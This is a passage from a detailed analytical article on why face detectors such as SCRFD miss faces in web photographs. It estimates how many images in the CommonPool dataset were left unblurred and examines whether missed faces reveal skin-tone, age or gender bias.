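Half-turned faces caused little trouble, but all four detectors did worst on profiles, where the scores of the two lightweight detectors, MTCNN and BlazeFace, fell far more than the others. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 25 profiles, in which case RetinaFace's drop from 82% to 76% would amount to one or two faces. The figures also understate how many faces the detectors located. Mittal and colleagues drew loose boxes around faces, while DSFD and RetinaFace drew tight ones, so some correct detections were counted as misses, especially on small faces.

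The camera's height can change the view too. In the kiosk test, Dlib's estimated miss rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest person to 22.8% for the tallest. Cook and colleagues do not explain this result, but a fixed camera may have photographed tall people from below or cut off part of their heads.

### Hands, masks, glasses and other people

A covering hides some of the features that signal a face and adds edges that don't belong to one. It also makes the face's outline harder to predict. SCRFD's score estimates how well its box will fit, so uncertainty about where the chin sits under a scarf should lower the score even if the eyes are clear.

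In the kiosk photographs, glasses raised the Haar cascade's estimated miss rate from 1.79% to 11.88%, more than a head covering did. Sirotin explains in Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* that a mask disrupts the contrast around the face, particularly when the mask is bright white and the skin is darker. A bright mask can also make a camera reduce its exposure, which darkens the visible skin.

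Standard tests probably underestimate this problem. DARK FACE's labellers marked only the exposed skin of partly covered faces and ignored mostly covered ones. Under that rule, a detector would not be penalised for missing a woman whose veil shows only her eyes, although people who know her might recognise her.

When another person's head covers a face, SCRFD may also discard the covered face's box as a duplicate of the front face's box, because the two overlap.

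### Blur and compression

Blur spreads the edge between an eye and the surrounding skin over several pixels, which weakens the pattern a detector uses to find faces. It matters less when the original image is large, because shrinking the image also shrinks the blur. If a moving child leaves a smear 20 pixels long in a photograph 3,000 pixels wide, the smear is 1.5 pixels long in CommonPool's 224-pixel input. In a picture that was already 224 pixels wide on the website, a 20-pixel smear stays 20 pixels long.

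In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) applied 15 kinds of artificial damage (noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults) to 66,662 photographs, at five levels of severity. They then ran the face detectors of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on more than five million images. They counted an error when a service found a different number of faces in the damaged copy than in the original.

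On clean photographs the error rate was well below 1%. On damaged ones, the lowest average for any service on any dataset was 7%. Noise and zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving towards its subject, were among the hardest kinds of damage. Google's service handled noise better than the other two. The test compared each service's results with its own face count on the clean photograph, so it left out faces that the service had missed from the start. It also counted extra false boxes as errors, so 7% is not a miss rate.

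### Faces that are rare in the training photographs

The way SCRFD trains gives rare faces low scores. The network can't memorise every face, so it gives similar scores to patches that look alike to it. Suppose that some of the patches in such a group show a face, for which the predicted box reaches an IoU of 0.8, and the rest show background. The score that gives the lowest average penalty under Generalised Focal Loss, SCRFD's score penalty, depends on the mixture:

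| Share of similar patches that show a face | Best score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.25 |

An ordinary frontal face belongs in a group like the one in the top row. The network may process the face of a child painted as a tiger more like an animal than like most of the faces it trained on, which would put the child near the bottom row. The network would still draw a box around the face, but CommonPool's threshold of 0.3 would discard the box.

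WIDER FACE contains mostly typical poses and normal lighting, and Mittal and colleagues found that detectors trained on it did better on such faces. More varied training data can help. When they further trained part of MTCNN on 1,486 faces from their own collection, its average accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. Some of that gain may come from learning to draw looser boxes like those in their collection.

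Age affects detection in ways that rarity alone would not predict. Dooley and colleagues found more errors for older people in every dataset and with every service they tested. In one dataset of cropped portraits, the two oldest groups had roughly 25% more errors than the two youngest, which covered children up to seven. But these were damaged pictures with one centred face, so the results don't show how a detector handles a newborn lying sideways in a blanket.

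WIDER FACE can't provide a miss rate for faces with scars, facial differences or face paint, because its labels describe pose, covering, lighting and blur but not these features. A detector can therefore score well on the dataset and still often miss people with an unusual appearance.

### Screenshots, scans, posters and drawings

Many web images contain another picture, and the face in the inner picture is often small. In a phone screenshot of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a face in a profile picture might be 70 pixels wide. It shrinks to 8 pixels in SCRFD's input, but it is still 70 pixels wide for anyone who downloads the full-size screenshot. Profile pictures are also often cropped to a circle, which cuts off the hair and shoulders that help detectors find small faces.

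By the same arithmetic, a face 2 centimetres wide on an A4 CV scanned at 300 dots per inch is 236 pixels wide in the scan and 15 in SCRFD's input. Scans are also often black and white, and Mittal and colleagues report that MTCNN and BlazeFace failed on greyscale images. A collage of 16 portraits is less of a problem, since each face may still be nearly 30 pixels wide at an input size of 224 pixels. On a yearbook page with ten rows of ten portraits, each face would be about 11 pixels wide.

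Posters and drawings complicate the definition of a face. Wang and colleagues note that many pictures in WIDER FACE are paintings or advertisements, so detectors trained on it learn from more than ordinary snapshots. A false alarm on a cartoon character does no harm to privacy, but a missed portrait of a real person on a poster leaves that person exposed. Counting drawn faces also changes the measured recall. If a detector finds 72 of 80 photographed faces and 8 of 20 drawn ones, its recall is 90% without the drawings and 80% with them.

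### How the causes add up

Suppose the newspaper's football photograph also shows a substitute sitting in the shade of the dugout, looking towards the sunlit pitch. The camera exposes for the pitch, so the child's face is dark, and it is visible only in profile. Shrinking the photograph from 3,000 to 512 pixels averages about 34 original pixels into each new one. This removes much of the noise but leaves the low contrast, and the face is only 9 pixels wide when SCRFD processes it.

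In its last step, the network adds up its evidence for a face into a single number z and converts it into a score, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, a large, well-lit frontal face has z = 1.4 and a score of 0.80. If small size, darkness and the side view each lower z by 0.8, any one of them reduces the score to about 0.65 and any two to 0.45. All three reduce it to 0.27, and the threshold removes the box. Real effects won't add up this neatly, but the example explains why a detector that can handle each difficulty separately can still miss the substitute.

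Removing one difficulty can therefore be enough for the detector to find a face. Brightening the same photograph would bring the score back to 0.45, although the face would still be small and in profile. *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the DSFD detector on the DARK FACE dataset. Its brightening method improved on others most clearly in crowded scenes and dim areas, where faces were small or partly hidden.

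## How many faces the CommonPool blurring missed

Researchers have checked CommonPool's face boxes twice. The dataset's builders inspected 3,293 random images by eye for their 2023 paper. In 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 images and inspected only those where it found a face and SCRFD had found none, so their check could not catch faces that both detectors missed. Together, the checks suggest that between 100 million and about 250 million of the roughly 2 billion images that show a face have at least one missed face.

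### The builders' check of 3,293 images

Gadre and colleagues ran both SCRFD and Rekognition on these images. An image counted as a failure if even one face was missed, not including cartoons and other drawn faces. They published the three percentages at the top of this table, and the author calculated the counts below them.

| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |
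| Accuracy (share of all images judged correctly) | 93.87% | 96.57% |
| Images with faces, all of them marked | 478 | 495 |
| Images with at least one missed face | 50 | 33 |
| Images without a real face but with a box | 152 | 80 |
| Images without a face or a box | 2,613 | 2,685 |

F is the unknown number of images with faces. SCRFD's recall of 90.53% means that it missed 0.0947 × F of them. Its precision of 75.87% means that 24.13% of the images it flagged had no face, which comes to 0.288 × F. Together, the two kinds of error add up to 0.383 × F. Accuracy was 93.87%, so they must also equal 6.13% of the 3,293 images, or 202, which makes F 528. Rekognition's three percentages also give 528, so the reconstruction is probably right.

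SCRFD missed a face in 50 of 3,293 images, or 1.5%. At that rate, it would have missed faces in about 195 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion images. Because the sample had only 50 images with missed faces, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 145 to 255 million.

Rekognition, the more expensive detector, would have cut the number of images with missed faces by a third, but its 33 failures still correspond to about 128 million images. The dataset's builders acknowledge in its documentation that face detection "could fail".

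The figure of 195 million is probably too low as a count of all images with an unblurred face. The inspectors judged only clearly visible faces, so they may not have counted an out-of-focus spectator in the tenth row. They may also have overlooked some faces, as Amazon Mechanical Turk workers did in ImageNet's volleyball photographs.

### The audit of 100,000 images

Hong and colleagues used Rekognition to choose which images to inspect, which spared them from looking at all 100,000. They compared its results with the boxes in CommonPool's table:

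1. SCRFD had marked at least one face in about 25,000 of the images, and Rekognition marked at least one in about 19,000.
2. In about 3,000 images, Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD.
3. In 1,445 of those 3,000, SCRFD had found no face at all.
4. Hong and colleagues sorted the 1,445 by hand. They found 854 with human faces (59.1%), 357 with drawings or cartoons (24.7%) and 234 in which Rekognition was simply wrong (16.2%).

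The 854 images are confirmed misses, and the download script leaves them entirely unblurred. Most of the faces are small, and some are too poor in quality to recognise, but Hong and colleagues also found many high-quality ones.

Each image in the sample represents 128,000 in the full pool, so the 854 images with missed faces correspond to about 109 million. Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 100 to 119 million. This interval is much narrower than the one from the builders' check because it is based on 854 misses instead of 50.

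SCRFD also drew boxes at different rates in the two checks. It marked a face in about 25% of images in the audit, but in at most 680 of 3,293 (21%) in the builders' check, even if every image with a missed face also had a box on another face. The gap is too large to be chance, and neither paper explains it. If the published boxes are more numerous than those the builders tested, they may also cover more real faces, which would make the estimate of 195 million somewhat too high.

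### Why some accounts say 102 million and others 100 million

In the first version of the audit, from June 2025, Hong and colleagues give an interval of 102 to 117 million images, and in its summary they write that the blurring missed an estimated 102 million. In the later version they write "at least 100 million". They counted the same 854 images in both versions and changed only the statistics.

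If random samples contain 854 such images on average, the count has a standard deviation of about 29 (the square root of 854), and 1.96 times that is 57. This gives the first interval, a plausible range of 797 to 911 images, or 102 to 117 million in the pool.

The later version uses a Bonferroni adjustment because the paper reports several intervals. If a paper gives five 95% intervals, the chance that at least one excludes the true value can be as high as 25%. The adjustment divides the permitted 5% among the intervals, which makes each one wider. For the missed faces, the range grows to about 781 to 927 images, or 100 to 119 million. The same adjustment lowers the audit's estimate of images showing CVs from at least 142,000 to at least 136,000.

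The journalist Eileen Guo reported the audit for MIT Technology Review in *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples* (2025), four weeks after the first version came out. The paper has since appeared in the proceedings of the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law. UW Law, where one of the paper's authors teaches, gives the later figure for CVs in a *Focus on Faculty* notice. Accounts that say 102 million faces were missed use the bottom of the first interval. In both versions, the best single estimate from the count is 109 million images, not faces.

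### Misses the audit left out

Hong and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, partly because they sorted only the images in which SCRFD had found no faces. They did not sort the other 1,550 or so, in which SCRFD had found at least one face but fewer than Rekognition had. The football team's photograph, with boxes on nine of its eleven children, would be in this second group if Rekognition marked all eleven, so it would not be among the 854.

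Nobody has published how many of these 1,550 images really show a missed face. If the share were 59%, as in the 1,445, they would add about 117 million images, for a total of around 226 million. If it were one third, they would add 66 million, for a total of 175 million. The true share could be higher than 59%, because a photograph with one real face often contains others. It could also be lower, because Rekognition may have marked a poster or a pattern on a shirt in some of these images.

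The audit also compared how many faces each detector found, not where they were. Suppose SCRFD marks a football and misses the child holding it, while Rekognition marks only the child. Both detectors report one face, so the image isn't among the 3,000. This could happen fairly often, since almost a quarter of the images SCRFD marked in the builders' check had no real face.

These omissions help explain why the builders' check gives a higher total. At the audit's rate, about 28 of the 3,293 images would show a face that Rekognition finds but have no SCRFD box. The builders counted 50 failures, so the other 22 or so would be images like the team photograph, or images with a face that Rekognition also missed. The two counts can't be compared exactly, because the audit included very small faces that the builders' inspectors may not have considered clearly visible.

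### Faces that both detectors miss

The audit can't count faces that neither detector found, but capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals, is a standard way to estimate such hidden cases from the overlap between two incomplete searches. Suppose biologists catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

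Two face detectors can serve as the two catches in a capture-recapture estimate. If they miss faces independently, Rekognition should find the same share of the faces SCRFD missed as of the faces SCRFD found. The audit's figures allow only a rough calculation, because Hong and colleagues did not publish how many of the roughly 7,400 images that only SCRFD marked show real people. Suppose that 2,200 of them do, and that 17,000 of the roughly 17,600 images that both detectors marked do too.

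- SCRFD found a real face in 19,200 images, and Rekognition found one in 17,000 of those, or 88.5%.
- If Rekognition also found 88.5% of the images SCRFD missed, then the 854 are 88.5% of the total, which is 965.
- Both detectors therefore missed about 111 images, which stand for 14 million in the pool.

SCRFD and Rekognition almost certainly don't miss faces independently. A face 8 pixels wide in deep shadow is hard for any detector, so Rekognition is also likely to miss the faces that SCRFD misses. If the misses were independent, the faces that both missed would add only about an eighth to the audit's estimate. They probably add more.

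An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose 1,000 images each show one face. In 900 of them the face is easy to detect, and both detectors always find it. In the other 100 it is hard, and each detector finds it in 30, independently of the other. Both detectors then find 909 faces, each finds 21 that the other misses, and neither finds 49. The capture-recapture estimate of the number both miss is 21 × 21 / 909, which is less than one. The estimate is too low because the easy faces make both detectors look far more reliable than they are on the hard ones. A tendency to miss the same faces always lowers the estimate in this way.

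The builders' check gives a rough upper limit on how many images both detectors failed on, because its inspectors looked at every image whether or not a detector had marked it. Rekognition failed on 33 of the 528 images with faces, so both detectors can't have failed on more than 33. If their misses were unrelated, both would have failed on about 3. Scaled to the pool, these figures give a range of 12 million to 128 million images, before allowing for the small sample.

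A smaller count within the audit also did not depend on Rekognition. While looking for sensitive information, Hong and colleagues collected 139 images that show a human face and have a caption or visible text giving a full name along with a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 119 had face boxes, so SCRFD had found no face in the other 20, or 14%. Using the assumptions above, the 854 images that Rekognition found are only about 4% of the images with faces.

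The higher rate may partly reflect faces that both detectors miss. But it would be wrong to apply 14% to the whole pool, because the 139 images are not a random sample. The search selected images with personal text, many of them from news sites and blogs. With only 20 misses, the true rate for such images could be about 9% to 21%. Still, the 14% rate suggests that the audit's main figure is well below what inspection by eye would give.

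Inspecting a random sample of the roughly 73,500 images in which neither detector found a face could show how often both missed one. If 3,000 sampled images contained no faces, then with 95% confidence the share of such images with a missed face would be below about 0.1%, and faces that both detectors missed would appear in fewer than 10 million images in the pool.

### Images that no longer download

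Hong and colleagues could not examine the 21.4% of images that no longer downloaded. Their estimate for all 12.8 billion images therefore assumes that missed faces were as common in those images as in the rest.

The download failures were not random. Every download failed from one website that had supplied 0.4% of the pool, and the site now shows a login screen. Of all the failed links, 35.4% were broken or dead, and the server refused access to 19.0%. Some of the refused images still open in an ordinary browser, so a failed download doesn't mean the picture is offline.

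CommonPool's table still lists the face boxes for images that no longer download, so those images can be compared with the ones that do. In random samples of 1,000 images from each group, SCRFD had found an average of 0.587 faces in the lost images and 0.558 in the available ones. The lost images were also slightly larger, with an average size of 404 against 390. Hong and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, although a gap of 0.03 faces between samples of this size could easily arise by chance.

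If the lost images did have slightly more faces and were larger, SCRFD probably missed slightly more in them. The effect on the total is small:

| Rate of missed faces in the lost images | Images with missed faces in the full pool |
|---|---|
| None | 86 million |
| Same as in the working images | 109 million |
| 5% higher, like the number of detected faces | 110 million |
| Twice as high | 133 million |

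The author calculated these figures from the audit's 854 images. The first row is also the number that someone downloading the whole pool in April 2025 would have received, because images behind failed links can no longer be downloaded. People who downloaded it in 2023 got more, and their copies still contain those images after the source websites close.

### Images, faces and people

Both checks count images with missed faces, so the number of missed faces must be at least as high. A photograph of a stadium crowd with 40 missed faces counts once, the same as a portrait with one. Neither paper gives the average number of missed faces per image, so the 109 million images can't be reliably converted into a number of faces.

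The pool contains fewer different photographs than images, because its builders removed entries with the same link and caption but kept copies of a picture that appeared at different addresses. When they later searched a random 128 million images from the pool for duplicates, the strictest of their three settings left 99.8 million, so about 22% were copies or near-copies. The share would be higher in the full pool, because a larger collection contains more copies of any one picture. Each copy still matters to the person in it, since taking down one leaves the others online.

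Many users also download less than the full pool. DataComp offers random subsets of 12.8 million, 128 million and 1.28 billion images. At the audit's rate, these would contain about 109,000, 1.1 million and 11 million images like the 854 found in the audit.

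## What the undetected faces show about bias, and what they do not

Hong and colleagues also compared the faces SCRFD missed with those it found. The missed faces were smaller, had darker pixels and appeared to belong to younger people. These results describe which faces stay unblurred, but they don't establish that SCRFD misses people with darker skin more often.

### The comparison of 400 found and 400 missed faces

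Hong and colleagues started with images that they had confirmed to contain a single human face, then randomly drew 400 in which SCRFD had detected the face and 400 in which it had missed it. Rekognition had found the face in all 800. They compared the two groups on four measures, three of which came from Rekognition.

| Average for | Faces SCRFD found | Faces SCRFD missed |
|---|---|---|
| Area of Rekognition's box (unit not given) | 100.4 | 29.6 |
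| Pixel brightness | 119.6 | 98.2 |
| Share that Rekognition labelled female | 42% | 33% |
| Age guessed by Rekognition | 34.3 | 26.2 |

All four differences are significant at the 99% level, but the gender difference only barely is, and Hong and colleagues omit it when they describe the result. They used one-tailed tests, which check for a gap in only one direction. A two-tailed test with the same correction for multiple comparisons would give gender a p-value of roughly 0.02. The gender gap is 9 percentage points, but could plausibly be anything from 2 to 16.

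The box areas can't be in square pixels, because the average found face would then be only 10 pixels wide and the average missed face 5. They make more sense as side lengths of about 100 and 30 pixels. An average of 30 pixels fits the audit's finding that most missed faces had boxes smaller than 400 square pixels, or 20 by 20, since a few large faces would raise the average. In an image 400 pixels long, a 30-pixel face shrinks to 17 pixels in SCRFD's input and a 100-pixel face to 56, so SCRFD would be expected to miss smaller faces more often.

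The brightness result is harder to interpret because Hong and colleagues don't state whether they averaged brightness over the face or the whole image. They call all four measures "image-related variables", which could mean either.

If the measured gap of 21 brightness levels is based on averages over the whole image, skin tone can explain very little of it. A face 30 pixels square covers less than 1% of an image of 400 by 300 pixels. Changing its skin from the lightest to the darkest tone might lower the face's own brightness by 100 levels, but it would lower the image's average by less than one. Most of the gap would have to come from backgrounds, clothes and lighting. If the gap is based on averages over the face, skin tone is one possible cause, along with shade and underexposure.

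Hong and colleagues write only that the results "may possibly relate" to the skin-tone biases that earlier studies found in face and person detection. They tested each measure separately, so their analysis can't show whether missed faces would still be darker than found faces of the same size.

### Why brightness is a poor measure of skin tone

The gap in brightness is small compared with the effect of lighting on a photograph. A grey patch with a pixel value of 98 sends about a third less light to the camera than one with a value of 120. At the same exposure, a person's face darkens by that much when they move about a quarter further from the lamp. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *Skin Tone in the Wild* that strong light may make a person with the darkest of ten skin tones look like someone with the third lightest.

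Researchers who want to compare groups therefore need a separate measure of skin tone. They mostly use one of two scales that people apply by eye, or a number that a program calculates from the pixels.

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders in white patients. It sorts people by how their skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which "burns easily, never tans", to type VI, which never burns. Types V and VI, for darker skin, were not added until 1988. Doctors assign the type by asking patients questions, but computer-vision researchers usually have someone guess it from a photograph.

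Even when people answer the questions themselves, their Fitzpatrick type is a poor guide to how light their skin is. Howard and colleagues compared volunteers' Fitzpatrick types with readings from a colour meter held against the cheek. Measured lightness changed relatively little from one type to the next, and the types matched people's self-reported race more closely than the meter readings. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) report in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* that, in one test, the standard definitions of the types fitted only 42% of an ethnically diverse group.

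The calculated number is the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the lightness of the skin pixels on a scale of 0 to 100, and b is how yellow they are. Higher angles mean lighter skin. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) counts angles above 55° as light, 30° to 55° as medium and below 30° as dark.

ITA needs no human judgement, but it can't separate skin tone from lighting. If a person's cheek has a lightness of 40 and a yellowness of 15 in one photograph, the angle is −34°, which counts as dark. If stronger light raises the lightness to 60 in another photograph and the yellowness stays the same, the angle becomes +34° and the same person counts as medium.

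Cabanas and colleagues found this kind of error in photographs from the web, where ITA placed people with darker skin in the medium group because of the lighting. They then grouped the same faces by lightness and hue, and compared how well a program recognised emotions in each group. The same program's precision for surprise on dark-skinned faces was 83% with the ITA groups and 12% with the lightness and hue groups. Grouping by lightness and hue put only 52 of the 2,864 test images in the dark group, so a few faces moving between groups could change the result greatly.

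### How far human labellers agree

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, designed the ten-shade Monk scale to describe how skin looks and to cover a wider range than the Fitzpatrick scale. Google released the Monk scale in 2022. Labellers pick the shade closest to the person's skin in the picture and are supposed to allow for the lighting.

Labellers usually agree on skin tone only approximately. Matias and colleagues had independent labellers rate 1,000 people, using a ten-page set of instructions and reference photographs in different light. The labellers chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. If all ten tones were equally common, random guessing would give 10% and 28%. The labellers often had several photographs of each person, whereas a face from CommonPool usually comes with one.

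Where labellers live also affects their ratings. Schumann and colleagues showed photographs of 19 people to professional photographers in India and the United States. For one person, whom Monk had labelled tone 6, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States 5 to 7. With a larger pool of trained labellers from five countries, the median of 25 ratings was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. If an image's quality is unknown, Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

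Small choices in the labelling procedure matter too. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 165 people label skin tones and found that agreement changed with the order of the scale and with whether the picture included a face. They also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that label skin tone, only nine of which described their procedure, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported how many people had each tone.

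Errors in these labels can make the wrong cause look responsible, as well as making the real one harder to detect. Howard and colleagues simulated a face recognition system whose performance depended only on skin lightness. When they added noise to the lightness values, their statistical analysis could identify race as the cause instead. Race was recorded without noise and is correlated with lightness, so it could predict performance better than the noisy lightness values did. The same could happen in a face detector audit that estimates skin tone from dim web photographs and takes race from captions.

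### Ages and genders guessed by Rekognition

CommonPool has no self-reported ages or genders, so Hong and colleagues used Rekognition's guesses, which they warn may be unreliable because of the service's biases. The guesses are probably least reliable for the missed faces, which are mostly tiny. In a face 20 pixels wide, wrinkles and grey stubble disappear, which could make a person look younger. Part of the eight-year age gap may therefore come from Rekognition's errors on small faces.

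Hong and colleagues made one check of age by eye, and counted 48 images among the 854 (5.6%) in which the missed face was clearly that of a child under 13. They give no such count for the faces that SCRFD found, so we can't tell from this number whether SCRFD misses children more often than adults.

Rekognition also determined which missed faces the audit could compare. Suppose SCRFD misses 100 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and Rekognition finds 60 of the first group and 40 of the second. The missed faces in the audit would then be 60% lighter-skinned, although SCRFD missed the same number from each group. If Rekognition tends to miss the same people as SCRFD, the audit will understate differences in miss rate between groups, because it leaves out the people both detectors miss most often.

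The restriction to images with one face also leaves out group pictures, such as the football team, where many small faces appear. The small faces that remain come from other kinds of picture, such as the screenshots with sharp profile pictures that Hong and colleagues found among the misses. If younger people appear in such screenshots more often, that alone could lower the average age of the missed faces.

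### A group's share of the misses and its miss rate

Even perfect labels for the missed faces would not show which group SCRFD misses at the highest rate, because that also depends on how many people of each group are in the dataset. In the three invented collections below, a detector misses the same 600 faces, 400 of lighter-skinned people and 200 of darker-skinned people.

| Collection | Lighter-skinned faces | Darker-skinned faces | Miss rate, lighter | Miss rate, darker |
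|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 10% |
| B | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 10% |
| C | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 5% |

The 600 missed faces alone do not show which group the detector is more likely to miss. Two thirds of them have lighter skin in every collection, but the detector is twice as likely to miss a darker-skinned person in collection A and four times as likely to miss a lighter-skinned person in collection C.

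Web photographs probably resemble collection A most. Schumann and colleagues had people label the skin tones of 86,809 faces in Open Images, a large research collection of ordinary photographs, and the labels were strongly skewed towards lighter skin. If CommonPool is similar, most of its missed faces could belong to lighter-skinned people even if SCRFD missed darker-skinned people at a higher rate.

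The audit also sampled faces that SCRFD found, which makes it possible to estimate relative miss rates, at least among faces that Rekognition finds. If SCRFD missed 5% of the single faces that Rekognition finds, it would miss 500 out of 10,000 and find 9,500. With the audit's percentages, 165 of the missed faces and 3,990 of the found ones would carry the label "female". SCRFD would therefore miss 165 of 4,155 faces labelled female, or 4.0%, and 335 of 5,845 labelled male, or 5.7%.

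So the audit gives some evidence that SCRFD misses men more often than women, subject to Rekognition's errors in guessing gender. The same calculation would work for skin tone if someone labelled it in both sets of 400 images. Hong and colleagues did not label it, and brightness is not a substitute for it.

### How face size can create or hide a gap

A real difference in miss rates still has more than one possible cause. Small faces are much harder to detect, so a group whose faces tend to be smaller in photographs will have a higher miss rate even if the detector doesn't respond to skin tone. Face size is then a confounder, because it is linked to both the group and the outcome.

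In the following invented example, the detector treats groups A and B identically at each size.

| Group | Share of its faces that are small | Small faces missed | Large faces missed | All faces missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 2% | 13.2% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 2% | 7.6% |
| C | 10% | 49% | 3% | 7.6% |

In Group A, 40% of faces are small. The detector misses 30% of those and 2% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 13.2%. In Group B, only 20% of faces are small, so the overall miss rate is 7.6%. Adding darker-skinned or lighter-skinned faces to the training photographs would not narrow this gap, because the detector already works equally well for both groups on faces of the same size.

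Confounding can also hide a bias. Group C has the same overall miss rate as group B, but the detector misses group C's faces more often at both sizes. The overall rates match only because few of group C's faces are small. An audit that reported only the last column would find no disparity between B and C.

The gap between groups A and B still harms people. Out of every 1,000 faces in each group, 132 stay unblurred in group A and 76 in group B. The 56 extra people in group A are as exposed as they would be if the detector had missed them because of their skin. The gap also results partly from choices the dataset's builders made, since they ran SCRFD on 224-pixel images. The cause matters mainly for the remedy, because a larger input would help group A, while group C would need a detector that works better on its faces.

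Nobody has published the face sizes of different groups in CommonPool, but they could differ. Some people appear more often as the subject of a portrait and others in the background, and older or cheaper cameras take photographs with fewer pixels. Skin tone may be linked to any of these factors even if the detector is not sensitive to skin tone.

### Why the FairFace test found no bias

Gadre and colleagues, who built CommonPool, checked SCRFD for bias by running it on the validation images of FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. They report that it found the central face in every image.

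The result is informative about large, clear faces. FairFace has roughly 11,000 validation images, an average of about 1,500 for each of its seven race groups. If a detector finds every face in 1,500 images, its true miss rate for faces like these is probably below 0.2%. This rules out the kind of failure seen in some older detectors, which miss a person standing in front of the camera because of their skin.

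Testing SCRFD on *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) reveals little about the faces that CommonPool's blurring misses, because the dataset contains only faces that another automatic detector had already found. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran that detector on a public collection of Flickr photographs and kept only faces of at least 50 by 50 pixels. Any face the detector missed was left out, even if a person could see it clearly.

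FairFace's images are also crops around a single face, which removes the problem of small faces. A face 50 pixels wide in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide would be about 11 pixels wide in SCRFD's input for CommonPool. If FairFace's crop is twice as wide as the face, the same face would be 112 pixels wide in a 224-pixel input, or about ten times as wide.

The labelling probably removed more of the difficult cases, since faces in deep shadow or heavy blur are presumably harder to label. Three paid workers judged the race, gender and age of each face. If all three disagreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo asked three others, and they discarded the image if those disagreed too.

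The labels don't measure skin tone directly either. Kärkkäinen and Joo chose race categories partly because skin colour depends so much on lighting, and they found that ITA, a measure of skin colour, could not separate groups such as East Asian and white people. A perfect score in each race group doesn't show that a detector treats all skin tones equally, because a detector that failed only on the very darkest skin in dim light would probably get the same score.

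When a detector scores 100% for every group, the test is usually too easy to reveal differences. *FairDeFace* (2025), a set of tools for testing programs that disguise faces, takes good results from most or all detectors as a sign that a dataset's images are probably of higher quality. The builders' own figures also suggest that the FairFace test was too easy. In their check of ordinary CommonPool images, SCRFD missed a clear face in about 9.5% of the images that had any. At that rate, it would have failed on about 1,000 of FairFace's validation images. The FairFace test considered only the central face, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but that doesn't explain the difference between 1,000 failures and none.

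### A test that could answer the question

To find out whether SCRFD misses some groups more often than others in CommonPool, researchers would need labels for both the faces it finds and the faces it misses. One possible design has five steps.

1. Draw images at random from the pool and have people draw a box around every visible face, without showing them any detector's output. This includes the faces that both SCRFD and Rekognition miss.
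2. Have about ten people from several regions label each person's skin tone on the Monk scale, with "unsure" as an option.
3. Run SCRFD with the settings used for CommonPool.
4. Record the width of each face in SCRFD's input, and the lighting of the scene.
5. Compare recall between skin-tone groups, first for all faces and then among faces of similar size in similar light.

Mittal and colleagues showed that the labelling is feasible on a small scale. They drew boxes around 1,774 faces in 1,200 web images and recorded ten attributes for each face, including skin tone, gender and age. Labellers could mark the skin type as unsure for greyscale pictures.

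To control for lighting, researchers need to match on the light that falls on the person rather than on the brightness of the face. If they compared only faces of equal brightness, they would be comparing darker-skinned people in strong light with lighter-skinned people in weak light, which would remove much of the effect they want to measure. In one of their laboratory measures, Howard and colleagues corrected for lighting by subtracting the brightness of a plain grey background. Web photographs have no such background, so labellers would have to judge from the surroundings whether a scene is dim, back-lit or well lit.

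Recall across all faces shows which groups the blurring protects less, whatever the reason. Recall among faces matched for size shows whether SCRFD itself works less well on some skin tones. If the gap disappears after matching, the smaller faces caused it. If it remains, skin tone or something linked to it, such as hairstyle or head covering, plays a part.

The test would have to be large. If SCRFD misses 10% of lighter-skinned and 15% of darker-skinned people among small faces, detecting the difference reliably takes about 700 small faces from each group. If one face in ten belongs to a darker-skinned person and one in five is small, researchers would need about 35,000 labelled faces to obtain 700 small, darker-skinned ones. CommonPool has roughly half a face per image, so people would have to inspect about 70,000 images by eye. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000. Searching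 for images with darker-skinned people would reduce the work, as long as the search didn't depend on a face detector.

It would take less work to start with photographs that are already labelled. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and Schiltz (2026) labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of the faces in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, and found notably lower detection performance for Black people. WIDER FACE already has hand-drawn boxes and labels for lighting, so researchers could compare groups using faces of similar size in similar light. They would still have to shrink the images to 224 pixels to reproduce CommonPool's conditions, and use only photographs that SCRFD was not trained on.

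## Measured differences between groups in face detection

Since 2021, several teams have tested face detectors on photographs whose subjects are labelled by skin tone, ethnicity, sex or age. None of them used CommonPool's images, and only one of the studies below ran SCRFD. In most of these tests the detectors did worse on darker-skinned people, older people and men, but the gaps vary widely between detectors.

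### Skin tone and ethnicity

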